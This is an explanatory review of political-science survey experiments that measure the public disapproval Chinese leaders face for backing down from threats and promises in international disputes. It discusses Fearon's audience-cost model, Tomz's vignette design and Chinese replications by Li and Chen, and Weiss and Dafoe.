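# Survey experiments on what Chinese leaders lose with the public by backing down in international disputes

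## What is an audience cost, and how does a survey experiment measure it?

An audience cost is the public disapproval a leader incurs for threatening another country and then not carrying out the threat. Political scientists have used the idea since the 1990s to explain why some threats between governments work and others fail, and since 2014 researchers have tested it on Chinese citizens. Their main tool is the survey experiment, which randomly gives respondents different versions of a text, so that any systematic difference in their answers must come from the text. The text is usually a vignette, a short scenario in which the respondent's own government threatens, stays out, fights or retreats. The scenario may be hypothetical or based on a real dispute. The answers are useful in practice because a government that expects anger at home when it gives way has a reason not to, whether the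 dispute concerns an island, a tariff or a limit on artificial intelligence.

### Why a threat needs an audience

The argument goes back to James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), which starts from the difficulty two governments in a dispute have in believing each other. Each knows roughly what it would go to war over, but its rival does not. Saying "we will fight" has no consequences in itself, so a government that is bluffing will say it as readily as one that means it. Fearon modelled the crisis as a war of attrition, in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers a penalty at home, which grows the longer the public confrontation has gone on.

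A much simplified version of Fearon's model shows how audience costs can change a leader's choice. Suppose a leader would lose *w* by fighting, *c* by giving up the disputed thing, and *a* from the public's punishment for a broken threat. Before any threat, the leader concedes whenever *c* is smaller than *w*. After a public threat, the leader would lose *c* + *a* by conceding. If that sum is larger than *w*, a leader who would once have conceded will fight instead, and a rival who understands the leader's position at home can work this out. The rival also learns something from the threat itself, since a leader with no intention of fighting and a great deal to lose at home would have done better to keep quiet.

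The prospect of public disapproval makes a leader's threat more credible abroad. It is also dangerous, because two leaders who have both made public threats may each come to see retreat as worse than war. Fearon thought democracies would have the advantage in such disputes, since voters can remove a leader and most subjects of a dictatorship cannot.

### Why the historical record is a poor place to look

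The same algebra explains why historians have trouble finding audience costs. A leader who has made a threat retreats only when *c* + *a* is still smaller than *w*, and that is most likely where *a* is small. Where *a* is large, a sensible leader either avoids the threat or carries it out, and nobody gets punished. The retreats on record are thus a skewed sample, weighted towards the cases in which retreating was cheap. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, describe the resulting conventional wisdom: if the costs were big enough to see, leaders would anticipate them and never back down. Some researchers call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science for this reason. (Other historians and theorists suspect a simpler explanation, that leaders seldom face such costs at all.)

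In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), the Stanford political scientist Michael Tomz got round the problem by writing a hypothetical bluff and presenting it to a sample of Americans. In his vignette, one country sends its military to take over a neighbour. Tomz randomly varied whether a dictator or an elected government led the attacker, whether it wanted power and resources or was pursuing an old feud, whether its military was strong or weak, and whether its victory would hurt American interests. These variations keep the result from depending on one kind of crisis.

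Respondents then read what the president did. In one version he stayed out without making a threat, and the people who read it form the stay-out baseline. In the other versions he threatened to push the invaders out but ultimately did not, and these versions differed in how far he escalated before backing down. All respondents then said whether they approved, disapproved, or neither approved nor disapproved of the way the president had handled the situation, and answered follow-up questions about how strongly. Because respondents were assigned to versions at random, the groups did not differ systematically in their politics, age or temperament. The experiment also avoids the selection bias in the historical record, which arises because leaders choose which crises to bluff in.

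| How far the president went before retreating | Rise in disapproval over the stay-out baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Threatened force in words | 16 |
| Made a display of force | 16 |
| Used force, without American casualties | 23 |
| Used force, with American casualties | 32 |

Backing down from a verbal threat alone carried an audience cost, and a display of force did not increase it. The cost was larger when the president had used force, which fits Fearon's claim that audience costs rise as a confrontation proceeds. The last row is harder to interpret, because a president who loses soldiers and then gives up has both broken his word and wasted lives. A respondent may be angry about the wasted lives without caring much about the broken word.

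### Two measures that look alike

The figures in the table are differences, and the definition behind them is this:

audience cost = share disapproving after a retreat − share disapproving after staying out

Suppose 30 percent of respondents disapprove when the president stays out. Tomz's 16 points for a broken verbal threat would then bring disapproval to 46 percent. Only the 16 points are due to the threat, because the other 30 percent of respondents dislike seeing an invasion go unanswered and would have disapproved even if he had made no threat. On the same assumption, the 32 points for a retreat after casualties would bring disapproval to 62 percent. *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime* (Li 2018, written with Dingding Chen), which reports a Chinese replication of Tomz's experiment, calls the difference in disapproval between backing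 down and staying out the "absolute audience cost".

A second measure turns up in much of the Chinese research, and readers can easily take it for the first. Kai Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, and Alastair Iain Johnston wanted to know what a government could do to make a retreat easier. Their survey experiment, which they ran in China in 2015, tested several justifications, meaning the reasons a government gives its own public for retreating. The abstract on HKU's page *Professor Kai QUEK* reports changes in approval "over a baseline level of support for making concessions". That is a plain-concession baseline, a comparison group whose government concedes without a justification. The measure is:

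effect of a justification = share approving a justified retreat − share approving a plain concession

The two results cannot simply be subtracted, so a 12-point gain from a good justification does not necessarily reduce a 16-point audience cost to 4 points. An invented example, in which both measures come from one experiment, shows why.

| Group (invented figures, percent) | Disapprove | Neutral | Approve |
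|---|---|---|---|
| Government stayed out | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Government threatened, then conceded without a justification | 46 | 24 | 30 |
| Government threatened, then conceded with a justification | 46 | 12 | 42 |

The audience cost here is 46 − 30 = 16 points, and the justification raises approval by 42 − 30 = 12 points. It wins over half of the people who had no opinion but none of those who disapproved, so on the first measure the audience cost of the justified retreat is still 16 points. A different justification might have moved people from disapproval to no opinion without changing approval, in which case the second measure would have shown no effect.

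In actual studies, the two numbers are even harder to compare because they usually come from different samples and scenarios. The first scenario involves one foreign country invading another, while the second involves a territorial dispute of China's own. A respondent who doesn't mind a broken promise to defend a foreign country may still object to backing down over an island China claims. Each measure is sound for its own purpose, but the public support a leader loses by breaking a threat can't be added to or subtracted from the support an explanation wins back.

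### What the public is punishing

Tomz's subtraction combines two reactions, because the president who threatened and retreated, unlike the one who stayed out, both threatened force and broke his word. *Decomposing Audience Costs*, by Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016), identifies this problem and divides the cost into an inconsistency cost, which is punishment for saying one thing and doing another, and a belligerence cost, which is punishment for threatening force at all. Someone who thinks the country had no business in a distant war will rate the president lower as soon as he makes the threat, and may be relieved when he drops it. The standard comparison counts this person as evidence that the public punishes broken threats. After an experiment meant to separate the two motives, Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier designs may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency.

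This distinction matters for Fearon's argument because a leader incurs the belligerence cost by making the threat, whether war or retreat follows, so it gives the leader no reason to carry the threat out. Only the inconsistency cost corresponds to *a* in the algebra above. If half of Tomz's 16 points were belligerence cost (a figure chosen only for illustration), a verbal threat would commit the president half as strongly as the full 16 points imply.

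A leader deciding whether to back down can no longer stay out of the dispute and must choose between retreating and fighting. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Robert Trager and Lynn Vavreck object that Tomz's design shows that audience costs exist but does not weigh them against the political costs of going to war. They therefore measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war, in two large American survey experiments. Their objection applies to any study that compares backing down with staying out. For example, a 16-point loss from retreating will not push a leader into a war that would lose him 25 points.

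A leader can also be inconsistent by promising restraint and then using force. In 2017, Quek called the resulting disapproval a type II audience cost, to distinguish it from the traditional type I. He divided it into an inconsistency cost and the loss of a "nonbelligerence dividend," the credit a leader had earned by promising not to fight. Type I costs can make threats more credible, and type II costs can do the same for promises, because a rival has some reason to believe a pledge of peace if the public will punish its government for breaking it. Han and Fu have since tested both types with Chinese respondents in a survey experiment on territorial disputes, *Reducing Audience Costs from Backing Down or Backing In*.

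### From American voters to Chinese citizens

Tomz's result has held up well across democracies. In *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024) ran four well-known international relations experiments, including one on audience costs, in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, and found a high level of agreement across the seven countries. However, all seven hold competitive elections, and Fearon expected an audience's power to punish leaders to come from elections.

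Jessica Weeks, an American political scientist, disputed that expectation in 2008. A dictator, she argued, can face audience costs too, provided that three conditions hold:

1. Some domestic group has the means and the incentive to act together and punish the leader.
2. That group regards backing down after a threat as worse than conceding without having made one.
3. Foreign governments can see that the leader runs this risk.

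Autocracies differ on the first condition. Members of a ruling group will move against a leader only if each expects enough of the others to join in, and a leader who personally controls the security services and hands out the high offices can keep them from learning whether the others would. Nikita Khrushchev had no such control. The men who removed him in 1964 first secured the support of the KGB, the Soviet secret police, and nearly all of them kept their posts afterwards. Weeks expected single-party regimes like this to generate audience costs about as well as democracies do, and regimes built around one man to be bad at it.

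Weeks tested this on military disputes between 1946 and 1999 by counting how often the threatened state responded with military action, reasoning that states resist less when they believe the threat. The estimated probability of resistance was about 0.27 against both democracies and single-party regimes, and 0.48 against personalist regimes. This evidence is indirect because a state may give in for reasons unrelated to the other leader's position at home, and she controlled only for those she could measure, such as relative power and the issue at stake.

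Weeks supported her second condition mostly by argument, seeing no clear reason why audiences in an autocracy should value a leader's credibility or competence less than voters do. A survey could test the condition, because it is almost word for word the comparison in Tomz's experiment. However, surveys reach ordinary people, while the audience Weeks had in mind consists of regime insiders, such as the members of a politburo or a junta. Her theory does not require ordinary people to be engaged.

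China was the natural place to try the experiment in an autocracy. Under Weeks's theory, leaders of single-party states like China should face audience costs, and Li adds that China is the world's most powerful autocracy, with disputes in Asia that could turn into wars. It was also a practical choice, because Chinese and foreign scholars were already running opinion surveys across the country, some on subjects as sensitive as corruption, whereas many other autocracies restrict access. Li and Chen first gave Chinese respondents a translated version of Tomz's vignette in February 2014.

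## Do Chinese citizens disapprove when their government makes a threat and then retreats?

Chinese citizens do disapprove, by a margin close to that found among Americans. When Li and Chen gave Chinese respondents Tomz's invasion scenario, disapproval was 12 percentage points higher if the government had verbally threatened force and then done nothing than if it had stayed out. The American figure was 16 points. Li and Chen ran the experiment with 1,037 adults in February 2014 and again with 2,224 in October 2014. In May 2015 they gave 2,114 others a scenario in which China promised to join a United Nations peacekeeping mission and then broke its promise, and disapproval rose there too.

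Li and Chen (2021), in *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime*, conclude that empty threats and commitments expose the Chinese government to substantial disapproval. The article's abstract matches the March 2018 preprint on this conclusion and on the total of 5,375 respondents. The effect sizes below come from the preprint and may differ in places from those in the article.

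### The American vignette in Chinese

The 2014 respondents read that Country A had sent its military to take over its neighbour, Country B, with the same random variations in the background as in the American version. But Americans read in the introduction that their country had faced such a situation many times and probably would again, whereas Chinese respondents read that it was a hypothetical question that China might encounter in the future (Tomz 2009, *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, for the American text).

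One-fifth of the respondents then read that the Chinese government stayed out. The others read that it backed down after taking one of Tomz's four steps, which ranged from a verbal threat to a use of force with Chinese casualties.

SoJump, a Chinese internet marketing research firm, drew the respondents from a panel of 2.6 million people who had signed up to answer surveys. The respondents were younger, more urban and much better educated than the Chinese population. Nine in ten had a college degree, and about a quarter belonged to the Chinese Communist Party. Random assignment doesn't make such a sample representative of China.

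The February survey used Tomz's two-step rating question, and the October survey used a single five-point scale. Li and Chen grouped the answers from both surveys as disapproval, neutral or approval.

### How much disapproval rose

| What the government did before retreating | China, Feb 2014 | China, Oct 2014 | China, both surveys | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened force in words | 5.6 | 14 | 12 | 16 |
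| Made a display of force | 5.2 | 9.2 | 7.5 | 16 |
| Used force, without casualties | 2.3 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 23 |
| Used force, with casualties | 15 | 12 | 13 | 32 |

*Rise in disapproval over the stay-out baseline, in percentage points.*

The two Chinese surveys gave rather different results for the verbal threat, 5.6 points in February and 14 in October. The February figure is not statistically significant. Only about 200 people read each version that month, so the margin of error was roughly 10 points either way, compared with about 6.5 in October. Two surveys of this size could easily differ by 8 points by chance, and the new rating question may also have contributed. The combined figure of 12 is the best estimate, though two-thirds of the respondents included in it took the October survey.

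Tomz's 16-point estimate for the United States is also uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 22 points, so the experiments don't establish that breaking a verbal threat hurts a leader's public standing less in China than in America.

Nor were the Chinese respondents shyer about criticising their government. Across both 2014 surveys, 40.7 percent disapproved of what it had done and 33 percent approved. Working back from the group sizes, about 33 percent must have disapproved when the government stayed out, and about 45 percent after an empty threat. The American figures in Tomz are 33 and 49 percent. (Criticism of an imaginary government decision about Country B is of course safer than criticism of a real one.)

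Disapproval also rose in every version of the background story, by between 6.6 and 12 points. The smallest rise came when respondents read that the invasion would hurt China's economic and security interests, and one of the two largest came when they read that it would not affect those interests. The American results showed the same pattern, with rises of 16 and 26 points. The audience cost is only the disapproval that a broken threat adds to the disapproval of staying out. When the country's own interests are at stake, more people probably object to staying out in the first place, so the broken threat adds less. The Chinese gap could be due to chance, but in general a small audience cost does not mean that the public cares little about the dispute.

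Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran a separate pair of experiments in China about the country's territorial and maritime disputes. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, they also found that respondents disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force.

### Why the cost does not climb with escalation

Chinese leaders lost 12 points of public approval by backing down after a verbal threat, 7.5 after a display of force, and 6.8 after using force without casualties. The loss rose again, to 13 points, only when the fighting had caused Chinese casualties. For American leaders, the loss doubled between the mildest retreat and the one with the most casualties.

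Li and Chen suggest that the Chinese public rewards its government for showing strength more than it blames the government for not following through. On this account, the measured penalty is the punishment for not following through minus any credit for acting. If not following through loses the government 12 points at every level, a display of force would earn back about 4.5 points and a use of force about 5. The experiment can't confirm this, because it measures only the net penalty.

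A second possibility is that respondents see a government that has sent ships or fired shots as having carried out part of its threat. But the same steps never reduced Americans' disapproval of backing down, which rose once the president had used force, so this explanation also requires some difference between the two publics. That difference may be recent experience. Tomz surveyed Americans in 2004, when their country had troops in Iraq, and a president who starts fighting and then gives up may have reminded them of that war. Chinese respondents had no comparable recent war to think of.

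The dip in audience cost after a use of force without casualties is only borderline significant. Each group in the combined sample had between 626 and 686 people, so a gap between two groups needs to be about 5 points to be distinguishable from chance, and the gap between a verbal threat and force without casualties is 5.2. Both surveys do show the same order, however, with the cost lowest after force without casualties. It is much more certain that the cost does not climb as it did among Americans, since 13 points is far below 32.

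In Fearon's theory, each step a leader takes to escalate in public makes it harder to back down. These results suggest that in China, moving from words to a show of force makes it no harder, at least as far as the public is concerned. Li and Chen conclude that Chinese leaders may have more room to manoeuvre than democratic ones, because they can retreat from a display of force with only a modest loss of public approval, but that this may also embolden them to take aggressive positions early in a crisis.

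### Who moves from where

After an empty threat, disapproval in the United States rose 16 points, while approval fell 12 points and neutral answers fell 4. In China, disapproval rose 12 points and neutral answers fell 7.6, while approval fell 4.3 points, a change that is not statistically significant. Li and Chen read this as a sign that a retreat does not much bother the government's supporters, while moderates turn against it.

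This reading is plausible, but the figures are net differences between separate groups of people, so they don't track changes in any one person's opinion. Some people who would otherwise have approved may have become neutral while a larger number who would have been neutral came to disapprove, and the totals would look the same.

The American and Chinese publics look much more alike in their reactions to empty threats when studies measure disapproval instead of approval. An empty threat lowers approval by 12 points in the United States and about 4 in China, so a researcher who looked only at approval would conclude that Chinese citizens hardly care.

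### Age, education and Party membership

Li and Chen also compared the cost across five pairs of groups, pooling all four kinds of retreat.

| Group | Rise in disapproval (points) | People in the stay-out baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 4.9 | 280 |
| 30 and over | 14 | 357 |
| No college degree | 3.8 | 57 |
| College degree | 10 | 580 |
| Party members | 6.3 | 161 |
| Not Party members | 11 | 476 |
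| Women | 7.9 | 323 |
| Men | 12 | 314 |
| Little interest in international news | 9.8 | 117 |
| Much interest in international news | 9.8 | 520 |

The largest gap is between age groups. The paper attributes it to the patriotic education campaign that China began in about 1994, which it says made the younger generation less critical of the government. But a campaign to instil national pride could just as well make people angrier when the nation backs down.

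Another explanation is that younger Chinese are less nationalistic. The East Asian Institute (2025) at the National University of Singapore reports from several waves of surveys that young people take less pride in being Chinese, show less unconditional loyalty to the country and are more opposed to using force to unify Taiwan with the mainland. ChinaFile's *Surprise Findings* reports that Alastair Iain Johnston also doubts that nationalism is rising, based on surveys of Beijing residents going back to 1998. People who feel less strongly about the nation's standing would presumably mind less when their government backs down from a threat.

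Weiss analysed five surveys of Chinese citizens, internet users and elites, and concluded that younger Chinese may be more hawkish about foreign policy even if they are not more nationalist in identity. Hawkishness, like indifference, could produce a small audience cost, because hawkish young people may disapprove of a government that stays out as much as one that threatens and retreats. The preprint gives only the difference between these two levels of disapproval for each age group, and the levels themselves would be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

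The gap may also be partly due to chance. It is barely statistically significant on its own, and with five comparisons, at least one would appear significant by chance nearly a quarter of the time even if no real gaps existed. A single survey year also can't show whether the gap reflects age or generation. The oldest of those under 30 in 2014 are now past 40, and they may have kept their views or adopted those of older people.

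The paper calls a degree an important predictor of the audience cost, but the evidence for this is thin because only 57 people without a degree read the stay-out version. The estimated cost among people without a degree is 3.8 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the true figure could be well above the 10 points for graduates.

Party members seemed to disapprove less than other citizens when the government backed down. The paper treats this as its most intriguing result, since Weeks had argued that insiders hold leaders to their word in single-party regimes. Its explanation has two parts. First, promotion in the Party depends more on personal and factional networks than on open competition, which discourages members from criticising. Second, citizens outside the Party had grown critical of corruption, pollution and the gap between city and countryside, and Beijing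 had taken tougher foreign policy positions to divert them. A public encouraged to expect toughness is more likely to see a bluff as incompetence or as damage to China's reputation.

The gap between members and non-members may not need explaining. It is 4.7 points, about half of what groups of this size would need to rule out chance. Even a real gap would be weak evidence about Weeks's theory, because her insiders are the few people who can remove a leader, and the Party members who answer a marketing firm's surveys cannot do that. Ordinary members may also be more practised than non-members at giving the expected answer.

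In the United States, Tomz found that backing down reduced approval of leaders especially among politically active citizens. In the Chinese sample, by contrast, interest in international news made no difference to the loss of approval.

### A broken promise to keep the peace

Li and Chen had their own doubts about using the borrowed vignette in China. In it, a government threatens to push an invader out of a foreign country, and Americans can think of many times their government did something similar. Chinese respondents have the Korean and Vietnam wars as examples, but the "invading" country in both was the United States. The scenario also fits poorly with Beijing's official rhetoric about sovereignty and non-intervention.

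Audience cost theory, however, applies whenever a leader's deeds don't match their words, even if the words weren't a threat. The May 2015 survey therefore used a scenario in which a war between two countries has caused a humanitarian crisis and the United Nations has voted to send peacekeepers. In one version China remains neutral and does not take part. In the others it commits to the mission and then sends troops, never sends them, or sends them and withdraws midway. In every version the mission fails and the crisis gets worse.

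| What China did | Respondents | Disapproval | Neutral | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised troops and sent them | 530 | −0.1 | −0.6 | +0.7 |
| Promised troops and never sent them | 526 | +7.3 | +2.0 | −9.2 |
| Sent troops and withdrew midway | 531 | +10 | +0.9 | −11 |

*Change in percentage points from the 527 respondents who read that China stayed neutral.*

The first row makes this experiment more informative than the 2014 surveys, which had no version in which the government kept its word. They therefore could not show whether people objected to the threat itself or to its abandonment, which was Kertzer and Brutger's criticism of the standard design. In this experiment, the promise alone did not increase disapproval, and the mission failed in every version, so the extra disapproval must come from breaking the promise.

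The same row partly addresses Trager and Vavreck's objection that a leader who has made a commitment can't go back to staying out. Once committed, this government could either send the troops, without losing approval, or go back on its word. A leader deciding whether to fight a war would face a harder choice, because war does political damage that sending a small peacekeeping contingent does not.

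According to the paper, respondents viewed a midway withdrawal even more unfavourably than a promise never kept, but the 2.7-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

The starting level of disapproval was much lower than in the invasion scenario. About 16 percent of respondents disapproved when China stayed neutral, and 25 percent disapproved when it broke its promise to the United Nations. The average increase of 8.7 points is smaller than the 12-point increase after a broken verbal threat, but it is proportionally larger. Disapproval grew by about half after the broken promise, compared with a little over a third after the broken threat.

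This time the loss came almost entirely from a fall in approval, while neutral answers rose slightly. American respondents show the same pattern. The result weakens the idea that Chinese supporters of the government are unmoved when it backs down. Their indifference seems to have been specific to one scenario, about an invasion far away. When many people liked the policy to begin with, the government lost some approval by reversing it.

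### The reasons people gave

Li and Chen asked respondents for their reasons in the 2014 surveys, but fewer than one percent answered. In 2015 they made the question compulsory. Of the 1,057 people who had read about a broken promise, 264 disapproved, and 256 of those gave a usable answer.

The largest group, 158 people (62 percent), cited damage to China's international reputation and credibility. Some wrote about the government's "inconsistent attitude" or its "unfulfilled promise". Another 49 people (19 percent) said that the mission's failure would hurt China's security and economic interests, and many of them had read the version in which it would. Another 33 people (13 percent) thought that China ought to have taken part because it was the right thing to do, and some of them cited its duties as a great power. The few others had mixed complaints, including that China should never have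 gone when it had so many problems at home.

The paper treats reputation as the main source of the audience cost, and its strongest evidence is the comparison with people who disapproved of China's neutrality. Among those people, 28 percent cited China's interests and 58 percent said that taking part was the right thing to do, so both reasons were common even when no promise had been broken. Among everyone who read each version, roughly 5 percent complained about China's interests whether China stayed neutral or broke a promise. The share who complained that China ought to have helped was about 9 percent in the neutral version and 3 percent in the broken-promise version, while the share who complained about reputation rose from 2 percent at most to 15 percent.

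So reputation more than accounts for the rise of 8.7 points, but some of it seems to have replaced other reasons. Someone who would have criticised a neutral China for not sending troops may, if told that it had promised to help, criticise it for breaking its promise instead. The 62 percent therefore probably overstates how many people disapproved only because of China's reputation.

At the end of the survey, all respondents were asked how they viewed national reputation and whether countries needed to keep their promises. In 78 percent of the 2,017 answers, respondents said that reputation was very important and that countries, including China, must honour their commitments. It is hard to say no to such a question, particularly after reading about a promise, so the minority's answers are perhaps more informative. About 17 percent said that it depended on the situation. The other 5 percent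 put national interest first, and one of them said that the United States had broken its commitments and was still powerful.

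## Does the disapproval depend on how the threat was worded and what the public was told beforehand?

It depends on both. Chinese citizens disapprove when their government does nothing after an explicit threat of force, but they approve of tough talk that is too vague to commit the government to act. Reminders of foreign injustices from a century ago also make them more satisfied with their government, while reminders of recent American provocations make them less satisfied. Most of the evidence comes from two related studies by Jessica Chen Weiss, Allan Dafoe and colleagues.

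Li and Chen's respondents had read about a government that plainly threatened force, but real governments seldom make such plain threats. In July 2016 an international tribunal ruled that China's broad claims in the South China Sea had no legal basis. *Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea* (Weiss 2016) describes how Chinese state media then told users of the messaging service WeChat that the best response was to ignore the verdict. State media also insisted that China was ready to take whatever measures were necessary against "any provocation whatsoever" by the United States and its allies. That statement is bluster, because it sounds tough but is too vague to commit the government to any particular act or to let anyone judge a year later whether Beijing had kept its word.

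### Explicit threats and bluster

*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* reports two survey experiments that Weiss and Dafoe ran on national samples of Chinese internet users between October 2015 and March 2016. Both measured approval of the government's performance in China's territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical scenario, and the other reminded only some respondents of particular recent events before they judged the government.

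Hypothetical scenarios let researchers control everything the government says and does, but respondents are judging a dispute that never happened. Reminding respondents of real disputes involving their government avoids this problem, but researchers can vary only which events come to mind. A respondent who was already thinking about an episode will hardly change her answer when reminded of it, so this design probably understates the effect of hearing the news for the first time. People may also be more guarded about their actual government, and Weiss and Dafoe consider in their supplement whether self-censorship weakened the effects.

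As in Li and Chen's surveys, respondents disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force, but here the disputes were China's own. The article's abstract gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so it does not show whether the penalty when Chinese territory is at stake is larger than the 12 points in Li and Chen's surveys.

Bluster had the opposite effect. Respondents approved of vague threats even when no tough action came of them. There are at least three possible reasons:

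- People may value the statement for its own sake, because it expresses a position they share.
- They may not notice that the threat has failed, because it never specified what would count as carrying it out.
- They may think the government could still act.

Approval should fade as months pass without action if the third reason is the main one, but it could last indefinitely if the first is. Asking respondents for their judgement only once can't show which of the two is the main reason.

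### What approval of bluster does to the theory

In the simplified version of Fearon's model, suppose a leader would lose 10 by fighting (*w*), 7 by conceding (*c*) and another 4 by breaking an explicit threat (*a*). If he has said nothing, he concedes, because he loses 7 instead of 10. Once he has made the threat, conceding would lose him 11, so he fights.

Suppose the leader blusters and the public gives him a credit of 2 for it. He then loses 5 by conceding, instead of the 7 he would have lost had he kept quiet. If the public would give him the same credit in a war, he loses 8 by fighting instead of 10, and the gap between the two options is still 3. Either way, blustering has not tied his hands, because it has not made conceding worse relative to fighting.

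When the public approves of empty talk, a rival government learns nothing from bluster, because a leader who is bluffing has as much reason to talk tough as one who is not.

This does not refute the theory, which was always about threats that a leader can be caught breaking. It may even make explicit threats more informative, because a government that names a military act it will carry out is accepting a risk when it could have won public approval without one. But foreign governments have trouble telling explicit threats from vague ones, since many real statements fall somewhere between "we will sink the next ship" and "we will take necessary measures". A rival that dismisses all of them as bluster will sooner or later ignore one that Beijing meant.

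Some foreigners seem to discount what Beijing says. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* reports a 2022 experiment on eleven publics outside China, in which many respondents rated Beijing as less willing to use force after it had publicised a crisis.

Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, proposed that a government can use street protests to make its threats believable when words alone are not convincing. Anti-foreign demonstrations in an authoritarian state can turn against the regime and are hard to suppress, so a government that allows them takes a risk, and one that stops them shows that it wants room to compromise. Chinese police stopped would-be protesters in 2012, when the Philippine navy detained Chinese fishing boats at Scarborough Shoal, and put down anti-Vietnamese demonstrations during a dispute over an oil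 rig in 2014. Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, argues that risk to the regime is only part of the mechanism. In his account, vivid public anger also draws foreign attention to a threat, and the state's visible control over that anger reassures the other side that the threat is conditional and that giving way will end the dispute.

### Two narratives that make restraint easier to accept

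Weiss and Dafoe also tested two kinds of official narrative. One raised approval by justifying present restraint with the promise of future success, an argument Chinese readers know well from Deng Xiaoping's advice to hide strength and bide time. It is similar to the justifications that Quek and Johnston tested in *Can China Back Down?*, where a government explains itself as it retreats.

A survey of Chinese students suggests why such a promise might work, although it was not an experiment and did not involve a retreat. In *Modelling Chinese Youth Support for Military Intervention in the Diaoyu/Senkaku Islands*, Davies, Edney and Wang (2022) asked students about sending naval forces to the islands, which China disputes with Japan. Two of the strongest predictors of support were dislike of the Japanese government and the belief that China would win. Nationalists tended to support force partly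 because they were confident of victory. Militarists, who see force as an effective way to solve foreign policy problems, tended to support it partly because they disliked the Japanese government more.

If those links are causal, a narrative of future success suits nationalists particularly well, because they can keep believing that China will prevail and need only accept a later date. It offers less to people motivated mainly by dislike of the opponent, since waiting does not punish Japan. The data cannot confirm that the links are causal, because students who already wanted to send the navy may have convinced themselves that China would win.

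The other narrative, which recalls a shared history of injustice at the hands of foreign powers, also raised approval. In Weiss's 2016 account, internet users who read reminders of China's "national humiliation" between the 1840s and the 1940s were more likely to approve of the government's current foreign policy performance. This is surprising at first, because one would expect reminders of invasion and defeat to make people less patient with foreigners.

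It probably does. *How Do Narratives of Historical Victimization in China Shape National Identity*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports an experiment on 1,890 Chinese internet users who read the victimisation narrative that state media have promoted since the early 1990s. The narrative made them feel more humiliated on the nation's behalf, more convinced of China's superiority, and more suspicious of foreigners and of foreign governments in international disputes.

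The two results are compatible, because distrust of foreign governments and approval of one's own can rise together. The Communist Party did not govern China during the century of humiliation and claims credit for ending it. A respondent reminded of that century has reason to resent foreign powers and can judge the present government against a low standard.

Historical grievance is less closely linked to belligerence than commentators often assume. *Why Was China's Response to U.S. South China Sea Patrols So Mild?*, by Chubb, discusses a 2013 survey of 1,413 randomly selected adults in five Chinese cities. Young people were more likely than their elders to connect the maritime disputes with historical humiliation, but less likely to approve of military force and more likely to approve of compromise. Weiss included this survey in the analysis that found younger Chinese more hawkish, so the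 pattern differs from survey to survey.

### When leaders invoke a provocation

Political scientists often expect a foreign affront to produce a rally round the flag, a burst of support for whoever is in power. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* that leaders who denounce a foreign act as a provocation also arouse anger and demands for redress, and face greater disapproval if they then fail to take tough action. The claim covers hypothetical, remembered, exaggerated and real provocations. The evidence comes from two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment in which outside events, rather than the researchers, determined who experienced what.

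Weiss described some of these results in 2016, when the study was still a working paper. Some respondents read that the United States had sent B-52 bombers through the air zone China claims over the East China Sea. They also read that it had defied Chinese warnings against close-in reconnaissance flights, which had led to a collision in April 2001 that killed a Chinese fighter pilot. These reminders increased disapproval of the Chinese government.

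The quasi-experiment was possible because the survey was under way when the US Navy sent ships past Chinese-held features in the South China Sea on 27 October 2015 and 30 January 2016. Washington calls these freedom of navigation patrols and regards them as routine. The researchers compared people who answered before each patrol with people who answered after it, and found that approval dipped both times.

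The comparison works only if the two groups were otherwise alike and nothing else changed their minds, and neither condition is certain. Two days after the first patrol, the Party announced the end of the one-child policy, though that news seems more likely to have raised the government's standing than lowered it. The second patrol came nine days before the Lunar New Year, when many Chinese were travelling home, which may have changed who answered online surveys. It is somewhat unlikely that unrelated causes produced a dip both times, but with only two events it could be a coincidence.

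It is harder to tell what the dip was a reaction to, because respondents who answered after the patrol had experienced the patrol, the media coverage and the government's response all at once. Kwok (2015), in *'Harassment' and 'provocation'*, found that state outlets portrayed China as the victim of an illegal American provocation that directly challenged its sovereignty and security. Chubb noticed a good deal of restraint in the same coverage. The evening news on China Central Television called the patrol a threat to China's sovereignty but did not say that the ship had violated it. *Global Times*, a tabloid that usually takes a hard line, reassured its readers in four editorials that the patrols were not a major threat. The authorities made only verbal protests, and only one person, a pensioner, demonstrated outside the American embassy on 28 October.

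Approval therefore fell even though Beijing had tried to keep the incident small. The data can't show whether it would have fallen further with angrier coverage or whether people were disappointed because the coverage was so mild.

The randomised reminders avoid this problem, but the researchers, not the government, reminded respondents of the American flights. When a government denounces a provocation, it reminds the public of an insult but also talks tough, which Weiss and Dafoe had found the public likes. The net effect of a denunciation is the gain from the tough talk minus the loss from the reminder. The two patrols come closest to measuring that effect, since Beijing denounced both, and the loss seems to have been greater both times.

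### Provocation raises the baseline

Strictly, the disapproval that Dafoe and colleagues found is not an audience cost, because a government that does nothing after a provocation has broken no threat. In the algebra, a provocation raises *c*, what the government loses by giving way, but does not change *a*.

A provocation could therefore shrink the measured audience cost, as China's own interests seemed to do in the invasion scenario. Suppose a provocation raised disapproval of staying out from Li and Chen's 33 percent to 42 percent, and disapproval of an empty threat from 45 percent to 49 percent (the 42 and 49 are invented). The audience cost would fall from 12 points to 7, even though more people would disapprove whether the government stayed out or made an empty threat.

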